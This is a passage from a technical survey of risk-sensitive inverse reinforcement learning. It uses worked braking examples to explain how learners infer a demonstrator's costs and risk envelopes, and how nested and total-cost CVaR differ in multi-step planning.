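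Errors in the other direction do not compensate, because the learner's upper limit is the lowest braking it has observed. A driver who brakes by 0.45 produces the cut $q\le0.45$, which is too loose but removes nothing that belongs in the envelope. If each choice is off by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, the limit averages 0.4 after one choice but about 0.32 after ten, and it approaches 0.3 with more choices. At the traffic light, errors push the lower limit up in the same way. More data from an imperfect demonstrator therefore makes the inferred envelope too small, so the learner underestimates the person's ambiguity.

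Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, studied the general problem of recovering the parameters of a decision from noisy choices. They list three sources of noise: measurement errors, people who depart from their own best decision, and a model that has the wrong form. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) considers the same three. With noise, there may be no parameters that make every observed choice optimal. Some methods therefore let each choice violate the KKT conditions slightly and minimise the total violation. Aswani and colleagues proved that existing methods of this kind can converge to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data.

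They propose choosing the parameters whose predicted actions are closest to the observed ones in squared distance. In the braking example without a traffic light, this sets the upper limit to the average of the observed choices, if that average is below 0.5. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, and the estimate converges to 0.4. In general, though, the calculation is NP-hard, so no algorithm is known or expected to solve every case efficiently. One of their two algorithms searches over possible parameter values and is practical for at most four or five parameters, fewer than an envelope with many faces has. Singh and colleagues' likelihood model, which they use for planning over several steps, also allows for imperfect choices, but it lacks the outer approximation and the convergence guarantee.

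A change in the driver's attitude causes a similar problem. If the driver becomes bolder and considers only probabilities up to 0.3, the next choice produces the right cut. But if the driver becomes more cautious after a near miss and considers probabilities up to 0.45, no later choice can enlarge the approximation, so the learner keeps predicting the old behaviour.

Research on investors allows for such changes. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) treats an investor's risk tolerance as varying over time and updates its estimate as new portfolios arrive. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) fits a separate preference parameter for each period and penalises the squared change between consecutive periods, so that one odd decision is not mistaken for a change in preference. The learner can adjust these estimates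 up or down, whereas the outer approximation can only shrink. Discarding older cuts could let the approximation grow again, but it would also lose correct information about people whose preferences hadn't changed.

### Choosing which disturbances the demonstrator faces

Many choices give the learner no new information. Suppose getting stuck at the traffic light costs $a$ instead of 1. The driver who considers every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.4 chooses 0.4 if $a$ is below 0.2, and 0.1 if $a$ is above 0.8. In between, the driver chooses $(1-a)/2$, which gives both outcomes the same cost, so the cut removes nothing. If $a$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, three in five choices are uninformative, and most of the others repeat a cut that the learner has already made.

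In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the learner influence which situations the demonstrator faces. In a simulator, the learner can control the disturbances, such as what the car in front does. Each disturbance moves the system to a new state, where the demonstrator must choose again. The learner aims for states where the next choice will reveal a part of the envelope's boundary that earlier choices have not.

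Each choice refines the approximation in a direction that depends on how the costs differ between outcomes. Chen and colleagues compare the angles of these directions using cosine dissimilarity, which is lowest when two directions are the same and highest when they are opposite. The learner then samples the next disturbance at random, favouring those likely to lead to a direction unlike the ones it has already tried. In the braking example, a choice made without the traffic light cuts the approximation from above, and a choice made at the traffic light cuts it from below. These directions are opposite, so a learner that had seen only one of the two situations would favour disturbances likely to lead to the other.

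The active sampling scheme was tested on six combinations of a system and a demonstrator, over 30 episodes of 100 steps. With active sampling, RS-IRL converged faster and its results varied less. These gains are shown as curves without summary figures, so it is hard to say how many fewer demonstrations the scheme would need.

Active sampling does not fix the problem of mistaken cuts and may make it worse. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people answering questions about moral choices and found that active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when preferences were very unstable or answers very noisy. A learner that treats a wrong answer as correct may stop asking about the region that answer wrongly ruled out. The same risk applies to newer schemes such as *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference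 Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), which infers a risk measure based on prospect theory. It designs each question around the analytic centre of the possibilities that past answers leave open, a point chosen to be well away from all the boundaries. If an earlier answer was wrong, the true preference may no longer be among those possibilities.

Controlling the disturbances may also change the risk attitude being measured. If the car in front brakes unusually often because those situations are informative, a driver who didn't know the odds may come to expect more braking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RS-IRL assumes a fixed envelope. An experimenter could check this assumption by repeating an earlier situation near the end of the session and seeing whether the driver makes the same choice.

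## Inferring the cost and the risk measure together

When the learner knows the cost function, the expected cost of an action and its slope are both linear in the unknown probabilities, so a linear program can handle them. This breaks down if the learner doesn't know the feature weights either. Let $\phi_h^{[j]}(x,u)$ be the value of feature $h$ when disturbance $j$ occurs. A demonstrator with weights $c$ who plans for the distribution $v$ gives action $u$ the expected cost

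$$\sum_{j}\sum_{h} v(j)\,c(h)\,\phi_h^{[j]}(x,u),$$

and the KKT conditions now contain products of two unknowns.

With a second cost feature in the braking example, different combinations of cost and risk measure can lead to the same braking. Braking by $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, creates a mismatch with the car in front of $u^2$ if that car keeps its speed and $(1-u)^2$ if it brakes, and causes discomfort of $u^2$ in both cases. If mismatch has weight $c$, discomfort has weight $1-c$ and the car in front brakes with probability $q$, the expected cost is $u^2-2cqu+cq$, which is lowest at $u=cq$. A driver with $c=0.75$ who considers every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.4 plans for the worst case, $q=0.4$, and brakes by 0.3. A driver who cares only about mismatch ($c=1$) and puts the probability at 0.3 also brakes by 0.3, as does one with $c=0.3$ who is certain that the car in front will brake.

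The average of these last two explanations has $c=0.65$ and $q=0.65$. It predicts braking by about 0.42, so it doesn't explain the choice. In a linear program, the average of two solutions is always a solution, so no linear program in $c$ and $q$ can describe the possible explanations.

### A new variable for each product

Majumdar and colleagues proposed replacing each product $v(j)c(h)$ with a single variable $z_{jh}$. Since the probabilities sum to one and the weights do too, the products are non-negative and also sum to one. The learner then solves

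$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{j,h} z_{jh}\,\phi_h^{[j]}(x^*,u^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j,h} z_{jh}\,\frac{\partial \phi_h^{[j]}}{\partial u_k}(x^*,u^*)=0\ \text{ for every } k,$$

with the same inequalities as before for controls at their limits. This is a linear program again. Each observed choice produces a half-space that removes part of the set of possible $z$, just as it removes part of the simplex when the cost is known. To predict an action, the learner finds the $u$ whose worst total $\sum z_{jh}\phi_h^{[j]}$ over the remaining set is lowest, and never needs to separate weights from probabilities.

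For the driver with $c=0.75$ who plans for $q=0.4$, the products are:

| | Mismatch | Discomfort | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its speed | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Car brakes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Column sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The column sums are the weights, because adding $v(j)c(h)$ over all disturbances leaves $c(h)$. The row sums are the probabilities, because adding over all features leaves $v(j)$. Singh and colleagues compute these sums at every corner of the remaining set. Each corner gives one estimate of the weights and one distribution, and the smallest convex set containing all these distributions is the estimated risk envelope. The weights or the envelope can then be transferred to another task. Prediction also takes less computation than it would with the set of products, which can have a very large number of corners.

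### What the linear program leaves out

In the table, one row is a multiple of the other. A matrix with this property has rank one, and every matrix of true products has it. The linear program doesn't enforce it, and couldn't, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The program therefore also admits matrices such as this one:

| | Mismatch | Discomfort | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
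| Car keeps its speed | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Car brakes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Column sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

This matrix fits the observed choice equally well, since the slope condition in this example only requires the entry for mismatch when the car brakes to be 0.30. Dividing each column by its sum gives the probability the driver assigns to braking, which is 0.4 when thinking about mismatch and 1 when thinking about discomfort. Without the rank condition, each feature can have its own worst-case distribution.

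The set of products still contains all the true ones, so it is conservative. Suppose later choices show that the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the driver considers an option that causes one unit of discomfort if the car brakes and none otherwise. The driver values it at $0.4\times0.25=0.1$. The learner values it at up to 0.25, so it overestimates what the driver would give up to avoid it.

Separating the weights from the probabilities can make predictions worse. The second table gives braking a probability of 0.55, but the driver never considers a probability above 0.4. A learner that multiplies 0.55 by the weight of 0.75 predicts braking by about 0.41, although it has seen the driver brake by 0.3 in the same situation. Predicting directly from the products would have given 0.3.

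According to Singh and colleagues, the separation is exact when the learner has recovered the set of products exactly and all the set's corners have rank one. Neither condition is guaranteed, so they propose checking that the weight estimates from different corners are tightly clustered and that each corner is close to a rank-one matrix.

Neither check is enough alone. After the single choice of 0.3, five of the six corners of the set of products have rank one, but the weights on mismatch estimated from them range from 0 to 1. Moving the 0.25 in the second table up to the other row changes the probability of braking from 0.55 to 0.30 but doesn't change the weights. A set with corners like these would pass the clustering check and still give the wrong envelope.

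Singh and colleagues tested the procedure on their simulated system with five controls and three disturbances, this time hiding the weights of three randomly generated quadratic features. After 200 demonstrations, the weight estimates were tightly clustered near the true weights, and the recovered envelope closely approximated the true one. They present both results as plots without error figures. When the cost was known, about 20 demonstrations had been enough for a close fit. They used more here partly because three disturbances and three features make nine products, eight of them free to vary. Five controls supply at most five slope conditions, so a typical choice no longer determines the solution by itself. The convergence theorem doesn't extend to this case.

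### Learning the cost after the uncertainty has resolved

Majumdar and colleagues described the product program but used a different method in their own driving study. Once the demonstrator has seen a disturbance, the rest of the manoeuvre may involve no uncertainty. The demonstrator's risk attitude then has no effect on the remaining actions, so ordinary IRL can recover the weights from them.

For example, if the brake lights of the car in front are already on, the driver minimises $c(1-u)^2+(1-c)u^2$ and brakes by $c$. A learner that sees the driver brake by 0.75 can therefore infer that $c$, the weight on mismatch, is 0.75. The earlier choice of 0.3 then implies a probability of $0.3/0.75=0.4$, which is the correct upper limit of the envelope.

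In the driving study, the learner splits each recording into the periods before and after the car in front changes what it is doing. It fits the weights to the periods after the changes, then uses them to predict how the person would have reacted to the changes that didn't happen. It needs these predictions because the cost of a preparatory action depends on all the possible reactions. Finally, it solves the linear program used when the cost is known.

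This requires disturbances that arrive one at a time and last long enough for the person to respond. In the driving game, the car in front held each speed for two seconds before switching to a new one. The requirement is not met for a pilot in gusting wind, who has no such pauses, or for someone buying insurance, who has nothing left to decide once it is known whether the house burned down.

The person must also not already be preparing for the next disturbance. A driver who expects the car in front to change speed again may leave extra room even while its current speed is certain, and a learner that treats this moment as risk-free will attribute the extra room to the cost function. When Singh and colleagues extended the model to people who plan through several disturbances, the unobserved reactions depended on the unknown risk measure. Inferring an outer approximation of the risk envelope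 then became an intractable non-convex problem, so they instead fitted the cost weights and the envelope together by maximum likelihood.

Overestimating a weight makes the inferred envelope too small, and underestimating it makes the envelope too large. If the learner estimates the weight on mismatch at 0.9 instead of 0.75, it infers from the choice of 0.3 that the probability of braking is at most one third, and wrongly excludes probabilities between one third and 0.4. If it estimates 0.6, it infers a limit of 0.5, which is too loose. Such errors are most likely for crashes, because their cost is hard to learn from predictable situations.

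### When the losses are already in money

The problem of unknown weights doesn't arise if all the costs are sums of money, which Li assumes in his inverse optimisation of risk functions. The learner knows the available options and the loss from each one under every outcome, so it has to infer only the risk function. If that function depends only on the distribution of the loss, the learner must also know the outcomes' probabilities.

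Without a formula for the risk function, the search covers an infinite-dimensional set. Li proved that the search reduces to a finite convex program if each loss is convex in the decision and the reference function is of a type that includes expected cost, CVaR and the other common measures. The best-fitting function is determined by its values at a finite number of losses: the ones the person chose, the ones in any direct comparisons the person has made, and the ones that define the reference. The program can be solved in polynomial time if two easier tasks can also be solved in polynomial time: finding the best option for a weighted sum of the losses, and testing whether a distribution belongs to the reference's envelope.

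If the reference is coherent, a learner that minimises the largest difference from it will never infer a different coherent measure. If two coherent measures differ by 1 on some loss, they differ by 1,000 on a loss a thousand times as large, so their largest difference is infinite. In Li's example with two assets, the graph of the reference is a cone, and the inferred function keeps the cone's outer slopes but bends its centre to make the observed portfolio optimal. This suited the simulated investor, whose exponential disutility isn't positively homogeneous. It would suit an investor less well if their attitude to risk were unusual but coherent.

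Li's proof also implies that the inferred function can use only distributions in the reference's envelope. In the original braking example, without discomfort, the program has no solution if the reference includes braking probabilities only up to 0.3 and the driver brakes by 0.4, because that choice is optimal only at a probability of 0.4. A reference with a wide envelope avoids this failure, but it also makes the learner assume more caution where it has little evidence.

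### Choosing the situations

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner designs the situation in each round by setting the probability of every outcome under every action, and the person then chooses an action. From these choices, the learner tries to infer both the costs of the outcomes and the person's spectral risk measure. It starts with a finite list of candidate pairs that includes the true one.

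Their central theorem is that any two different candidates have no optimal action in common in at least one situation. The theorem requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, the action with the lowest chance of the worse outcome is optimal whatever the costs and the risk measure are.

The proof uses a simple kind of question. Let the three costs be 0, $m$ and 1. One action leads to the middle outcome with probability $p$ and the other leads to the worst outcome with probability $q$. Otherwise, both cost nothing. If $g$ is the distortion function of the person's risk measure, the person is indifferent when

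$$g(q)=m\,g(p).$$

A risk-neutral person with $m=0.2$ and a person with $m=0.8$ who uses CVaR at level 0.25 are both indifferent at $q=0.2$ when the middle outcome is certain. The learner therefore can't use this comparison to tell a low middle cost from a cautious attitude. Lowering $p$ to 0.2 separates the two people, because the risk-neutral person is then indifferent at $q=0.04$ and the CVaR person at $q=0.16$. If the learner sets $q$ to 0.1, the risk-neutral person risks the middle outcome and the CVaR person risks the worst one.

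To show that such a question always exists, Cheng and colleagues use each point of indifference as the next value of $p$. Starting from $p=1$, this gives $g$ the values $m$, $m^2$, $m^3$ and so on. If a second person with a higher middle cost $m'$ were indifferent at all the same points, their values would be $m'$, $m'^2$, $m'^3$ and so on, and the ratio of their values to the first person's would grow without limit as the probabilities shrank. This would require unlimited weight on the worst outcomes, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. A similar argument covers two people with the same costs but different risk measures.

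The assumption matters for questions of this form. A person with $g(p)=\sqrt p$ and $m=1/4$ is always indifferent at $q=p/16$, and so is a risk-neutral person with $m=1/16$. To tell them apart, the learner would have to offer an action that can lead to both the middle and the worst outcome.

After each answer, the learner calculates the chosen action's regret under every candidate, which is how much riskier that action is than the best action under the same candidate. It then gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\exp(-k\times\text{total regret})$, where $k$ sets the speed of learning. Only the true candidate is sure to have zero regret after every answer, and Cheng and colleagues proved that its probability tends to one if the learner asks random questions indefinitely.

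Choosing better questions speeds up the inference. For a given question and two candidates, the learner finds the best action under each candidate and computes its regret under the other. The product of the two regrets is large only if each candidate's best action is clearly worse under the other. One design picks the question with the largest product for the two most probable candidates. The other averages the product over pairs drawn according to their current probabilities.

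In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 possible questions, random questioning took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true candidate, while both designs were much faster. The candidates combined four CVaR levels from 0.5 to 0.8, three degrees of mixing with the expected cost, and three cost functions. But the cost functions all used the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and differed only in how they assigned them to outcomes. Choices between certain outcomes reveal that order directly, so the simulations didn't test the harder problem of telling a higher middle cost from a more cautious attitude.

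Cheng and colleagues also tried a true CVaR level of 0.76 with candidates at 0.74 and 0.78 but nothing in between. The learner converged on the closest candidate under the second design but never converged under random questioning. They count this in favour of the design, although becoming almost certain of a wrong answer is arguably worse than remaining undecided. No people took part in these tests. A test with people would require them to believe the stated probabilities and would have to use far fewer than 5,000 questions.

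### What has to vary

The product program and the questioning method require similar kinds of variation. Learning the weights requires observing the person trade one feature against another when the outcome is certain, or in enough different gambles to have the same effect. Learning the envelope requires gambles in which different outcomes are the worst.

The features must also respond differently to the disturbances. In the braking example, discomfort doesn't depend on what the car in front does, so a learner can't tell from any number of these choices how to divide discomfort's weight of 0.25 between the two rows of the table. A learner that could enforce the rank condition would not need this information, because it would have to divide both columns in the same proportion.

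The probabilities must also range widely, because a risk-neutral model can reproduce CVaR choices about rare events. A person who minimizes CVaR at level 0.25 and assigns the middle outcome a cost of 0.8 is indifferent at $q=0.8p$ whenever $p$ is at most 0.25, and so is a risk-neutral person with the same middle cost. When the middle outcome is certain, the CVaR minimizer is indifferent at $q=0.2$ and the risk-neutral person at $q=0.8$.

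Repeating a question with all the costs scaled up by the same factor provides no such information, but it tests the model. A person who answers differently is not applying a coherent risk measure to those costs.

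## Demonstrators who plan over several steps

A driver in traffic makes one decision after another while the car in front keeps changing what it does, and often prepares for events that are still seconds away. If the driver is risk-neutral, planning ahead raises no new question about how to weigh costs. The expected total cost is the same whether one averages over everything at once or one event at a time:

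$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{first event}]\,\big].$$

CVaR doesn't have this property, so anyone modeling a risk-averse driver over several steps must choose whether to apply the risk measure once, to the total cost, or again at every step.

### One measure for the total, or one for each step

Suppose a crash costs 100 and happens only if the car in front brakes hard in two successive periods. The car brakes hard independently in each period with probability 0.25, so the crash has probability 0.0625 and the expected cost is 6.25. The driver uses CVaR at level 0.25.

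If the driver applies CVaR to the total cost, the worst quarter of outcomes includes every crash. Crashes make up a quarter of those outcomes, so the risk is 25.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last period. If the car brakes in the first period, it brakes again with probability 0.25, so the worst quarter of the remaining outcomes are all crashes and the risk is 100. If it doesn't brake in the first period, the risk is 0. At the start, the driver therefore faces a risk of 100 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The worst quarter is again all 100, so nested CVaR counts the full loss, while the first rule counts a quarter of it.

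The gap widens with more steps. If the crash required ten brakings in a row, which has about a one-in-a-million chance, nested CVaR at this level would still be 100.

Nested CVaR also depends on when the driver learns information. If a single event with probability 0.0625 caused the crash, the nested value would be 25, even though the distribution of total cost would be the same as before. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs a similar case, in which two policies have identical distributions of total reward but different nested CVaRs.

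*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) describes nested measures as the more conservative choice. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers they spoke to had the same impression. But they show that applying a measure repeatedly can give a lower risk than applying it once to the total cost. Suppose a diversion sends the driver with equal probability onto road A, which always costs 10, or road B, which costs 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, each road has a CVaR of 10, so the nested CVaR of the journey is 10. The worst half of all journeys consists of the 2.5 per cent that cost 100 and another 47.5 per cent that cost 10. The CVaR of the total cost is therefore 14.5.

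### Time consistency

Suppose that, in the example with two brakings, the driver can take an exit after the first one, at a cost of 50 in lost time. At the start, a driver who uses the CVaR of the total cost compares two plans. Taking the exit if the car brakes costs 50 with probability 0.25, which has a CVaR of 50. Staying on the road has a CVaR of 25, so the driver plans to stay. When the car brakes, the driver recalculates, finds that staying now has a CVaR of 100, and takes the exit.

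The driver has abandoned the plan even though it allowed for everything that happened. This breaks the principle, stated by Shapiro and Pichler (2016) in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, that a policy designed before the random events began should not need changing later. For Iancu and colleagues, a person's risk assessments are inconsistent if one cost looks less risky than another today but will look at least as risky in every situation that can arise tomorrow. Here, staying looks less risky than the exit at the outset (25 against 50), but it is riskier after a braking (100 against 50) and equally risky otherwise (0 in both cases).

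Nested CVaR gives 100 for staying and 50 for the exit at the start, so the driver plans to take the exit and later does. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) reports that the only time-consistent measures are those that iterate one-step measures in this way. The nested and total-cost values are the same for expected cost and for the worst case, so there is no need to choose between the rules there, but the CVaR levels in between do require a choice. The two values are also the same for entropic risk, which isn't coherent.

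A driver who uses total-cost CVaR could also decide on a plan at the outset and keep to it, which makes three possible drivers:

| Driver with CVaR at level 0.25 | Risk of the journey at the outset | After the first braking |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, keeps to the plan | 25 | Stays on the road |
| Total cost, recalculates | 25 | Takes the exit |
| Nested | 50 | Takes the exit |

A learner that observes only the exit can't distinguish the second driver from the third, even though the second would pay up to 25 beforehand to avoid the road and the third would pay up to 50.

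Iancu and colleagues call time inconsistency "a staple of irrational behavior". That is a good reason to make a robot plan consistently, but it does little to justify assuming that people plan consistently.

### The nested Bellman equation

Nested risk makes planning much easier. In the risk-neutral recursion, uncertainty enters through an expectation over the next state. Nested risk replaces it with a worst case over a risk envelope:

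$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big\{C(s,a)+\gamma\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\},$$

where $V_t(s)$ is the risk of all costs from time $t$ onwards and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the envelope for the next state. If the envelope contains only the true distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Han and colleagues credit Ruszczyński with setting out the framework in 2010, together with versions of the standard solution methods. The name "Markov coherent risk" reflects the fact that the envelope depends only on the present state and action. The best action then depends only on the state and the time left, so the planner needs no memory of how it got there.

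The model maximises separately at every step, as if an opponent could pick a new distribution from the envelope each time. This suits a driver who knows the odds and deliberately overweights the bad outcomes better than one who is unsure of the odds. An unsure driver who has seen the car in front brake in nine periods out of ten would normally revise the range of probabilities they consider, but the model's envelope stays fixed.

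Nested measures are also harder to interpret. A total-cost CVaR at level 0.25 is the average over the worst quarter of journeys, whereas ten nested CVaRs have no such simple meaning. Iancu and colleagues asked how tightly a time-consistent measure can bound a given total-cost measure from above. The tightest coherent bound allows every combination of the first-step distributions and later conditional distributions in the original envelope. In the two-braking example, the total-cost envelope contains one distribution in which the first braking is certain and another in which a second braking is certain to follow a first. Combining them makes the crash certain, so even the tightest bound is 100, four times the original value.

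### Planning for the total cost

A planner that minimises the CVaR of the total cost does need to keep track of the cost so far, as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with its reserve $m$, shows. For a fixed reserve, the driver minimises the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds $m$. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem once the state includes the cost so far, and the planner can then search over $m$. With a reserve of 30, every further unit of cost counts for a driver who has already incurred 30, while a driver who has incurred nothing can incur 30 before any further cost counts. The two may act differently in the same traffic. In the exit example the best reserve is 0. With that reserve, staying on the road after the first braking has an expected excess of 25, against 50 for taking the exit, so a driver who keeps to the plan stays on the road.

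This dependence on the past may describe some people better than nested risk does, including most participants in Lazzati and Metelli's small test.

The cost so far is continuous, and many researchers considered it inefficient to track. They instead used a dynamic program that tracks the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this program is not exact for CVaR, no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

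The program starts from a correct identity. If the first event leads to state $s$ with probability $p_s$, then for any fixed policy

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\zeta}\sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s),$$

where $\zeta$ is a distribution over the states with $\alpha\zeta_s\le p_s$. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to choose the best action inside the sum, separately for each state and level. But the action can then change with $\zeta$, whereas a real driver has to settle on a policy before facing the worst $\zeta$ for it.

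Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with $\alpha=0.5$, restated here as costs with a constant of 100 added. With equal probability, the driver reaches a state that costs 90 or a state where the driver chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Choosing the certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and choosing the gamble gives 114, so the best possible value is 100. The program returns 96, which no policy achieves. It selects the gamble when $\zeta$ puts all its weight on the state with the choice, because the gamble then counts as only 60, but it selects the certain cost when $\zeta$ puts a weight of 0.4 there, because the gamble then counts as 150.

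The error understates risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it. According to Hau and colleagues, it affects many later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles, but not the programs that track the accumulated cost. Nested risk doesn't rely on this decomposition either. In IRL, a faulty planner would introduce a new source of error, because the learner would attribute the planner's mistakes to the demonstrator's costs or risk attitude.

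Choosing the wrong rule has a similar effect. Suppose there is no exit and the driver uses total-cost CVaR at level 0.25, and so would pay up to 25 to avoid the risk of two brakings. A learner that assumes nested CVaR and knows the crash cost solves

$$100\Big(\frac{0.25}{\alpha}\Big)^2=25$$

and gets $\alpha=0.5$. If a single braking is enough to cause the crash, the learner then predicts a risk of 50, while the driver's own figure is 100. To find out which rule the driver uses, a learner would have to observe choices about both kinds of crash.

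### Preparing for one disturbance and reacting to it

Majumdar and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the demonstrator looks ahead to only one disturbance. The two rules give the same result when there is only one uncertain event.

In their model, a new disturbance occurs every $N$ time steps and stays the same in between. During the "prepare" phase, before the next change, the demonstrator moves to a state from which it will be easy to recover. During the "react" phase, after the change, the demonstrator knows the new disturbance and responds to it. The demonstrator minimises

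$$C_{\text{prepare}}+\rho\,(C_{\text{react}}).$$

The demonstrator can plan a different reaction to each disturbance but has to prepare the same way for all of them. In their driving game, the preparation took up the last 0.3 seconds before each change of speed and the reaction took up the 1.7 seconds after it. To support the short horizon, they cite research showing that people don't look far ahead in uncertain situations.

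The earlier braking example shows how this reduces to a single decision. The driver brakes by $u$ in advance, which has no direct cost, and can correct by $r$ after the car in front acts. The cost is $r^2$ plus the square of the remaining mismatch. If the car in front brakes, the mismatch is $1-u$, and the best correction removes half of it, for a total cost of $(1-u)^2/2$. If it keeps its speed, the mismatch is $u$ and the total cost is $u^2/2$. A driver who considers every braking probability from 0.1 to 0.4 again chooses $u=0.4$.

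Suppose the car keeps its speed. The learner sees a correction of 0.2 but not the correction of 0.3 that the driver would have made if the car had braked. It can calculate the missing correction from the cost function, because no uncertainty remains after the change. The two possible costs are 0.08 and 0.18, and the linear program for single decisions gives the cut $0.08+0.1q\le0.12$, or $q\le0.4$, as before.

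The programs took about 0.1 seconds for each two-second period on a 2015 laptop. Predicting a driver's actions in such a period took one to three seconds, so the prediction could arrive after the driver had acted. The model also requires the demonstrator to know when the next change is due. Majumdar and colleagues put a countdown on the screen, and noted that without it a cautious driver might keep a large constant distance instead of backing off before each change.

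### Why a second disturbance breaks the linear program

When the demonstrator faces two disturbances in a row, its reaction to the first also prepares for the second, so the learner can no longer calculate the missing reactions before inferring the risk envelope.

Let $v(i)$ be the probability that the demonstrator gives to the first disturbance $i$, and $v_i(j)$ the probability of disturbance $j$ after it. Let $u_i$ be the control that the demonstrator would apply after $i$. The plan has an expected cost of

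$$\sum_i v(i)\Big[g_i(u)+\sum_j v_i(j)\,g_{ij}(u,u_i)\Big].$$

The learner observes the initial control $u$ and, for the one disturbance that occurred, $u_i$. For every other $i$, the condition that $u_i$ is optimal,

$$\sum_j v_i(j)\,\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial u_i}(u,u_i)=0,$$

contains both unknown probabilities and an unknown control. When the unknowns were probabilities and feature weights, a new variable for each product made the problem linear. The same substitution works for $v(i)v_i(j)$, but the unknown control still appears inside the slopes that these new variables multiply. This is what makes the problem that Singh and colleagues faced non-convex.

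### Fitting the envelope by likelihood

Singh and colleagues instead fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and learn only how far in each face lies. Given directions $a_1,\dots,a_M$, the envelope is

$$\mathcal{P}_r=\{v:\ a_j^\top v\le b(j)-r(j)\ \text{ for every } j\},$$

where $v$ is a probability distribution and $b(j)$ is the largest value that $a_j^\top v$ can take. If every offset $r(j)$ is zero, the envelope is the whole simplex. Raising an offset moves that face inwards. Singh and colleagues call the method semi-parametric, because it has a fixed list of parameters but can represent any envelope with flat faces if the list of directions is long enough.

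The driving study used eight directions, two for each of the four possible manoeuvres of the car in front. The eight offsets therefore set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. These limits can represent CVaR at any level, because the CVaR envelope is defined by an upper limit on each manoeuvre's probability. They can't represent a separate limit on the combined probability of two manoeuvres, which some other spectral measures impose.

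The second simplification limits the controls to a fixed set of plans. The learner groups the recorded control sequences with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keeps the centre of each group as a possible plan. It treats each recorded segment as a choice of the nearest plan. In the driving study, a plan lasted 1.5 seconds and the change of manoeuvre came after 0.7 seconds. A plan fixes all the controls in advance, so the model cannot represent reactions within a segment. If a driver brakes because the car in front has just braked, the model treats the braking as chosen before the manoeuvre was known, and may therefore count a reaction as a precaution.

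With a finite set of plans, the learner can work backwards through the tree of possibilities. It values a plan $\hat u$ for the last stage at $\tilde\tau(\hat u)=\rho_r(C(\hat u))$, where $\rho_r$ is the risk measure with envelope $\mathcal{P}_r$. For an earlier stage, it uses

$$\tilde\tau(\hat u)=\rho_r\Big(C(\hat u)+\operatorname{softmin}_{\hat u'}\tilde\tau(\hat u')\Big),\qquad \operatorname{softmin}_x f(x)=-\log\sum_x e^{-f(x)},$$

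where $\hat u'$ ranges over the plans for the next stage and the softmin depends on which disturbance comes first. This is the nested Bellman equation with the minimum replaced by a smooth version, whose slopes the learner can calculate. For two plans with costs of 1 and 2, the softmin is 0.69. It is below the true minimum, and it falls further as the number of plans grows. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues used an average of the plans' costs weighted by Boltzmann probabilities, which they found more stable numerically. With $\beta=1$ the average is 1.27 in this example.

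The demonstrator chooses a first-stage plan according to the Boltzmann model, with $\tilde\tau(\hat u)$ as the cost, and the learner fits the offsets and cost weights by maximum likelihood. It adjusts both step by step in the direction that raises the likelihood, keeping the envelope non-empty and the weights non-negative and summing to one. Evaluating $\rho_r$ requires solving a small linear program, whose solution also gives the slopes of the risk with respect to the offsets and weights. For a last-stage plan, moving a face slightly changes the risk only if the worst-case distribution lies on that face. The slope for a cost weight is the average of the corresponding feature under the worst-case distribution.

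The model applies the same envelope at every stage, so it assumes that the driver neither becomes more cautious nor learns about the odds along the way. It also assumes that the driver replans after every segment, looking two disturbances ahead. Nested risk alone would make the plan time-consistent, but the moving horizon can still change it, because each new plan includes a disturbance that the previous one left out.

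### How the work grows with the horizon

For each participant, Singh and colleagues used 15 plans for the first stage and 5 for the second. With four manoeuvres at each stage, a single decision has

$$15\times4\times5\times4=1{,}200$$

final branches, each with its own cost. The learner solves one linear program for each of the $15\times4\times5=300$ ways to reach a second-stage plan and one for each first-stage plan, or 315 in all. A minute of driving contains 40 decisions, so each step of the search requires about 12,600 small linear programs.

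With five plans at every stage after the first, each additional disturbance multiplies the number of final branches by 20:

| Disturbances ahead | Seconds ahead | Final branches per decision | Linear programs per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,200 | 315 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 24,000 | 6,315 |
| 4 | 6 | 480,000 | 126,315 |

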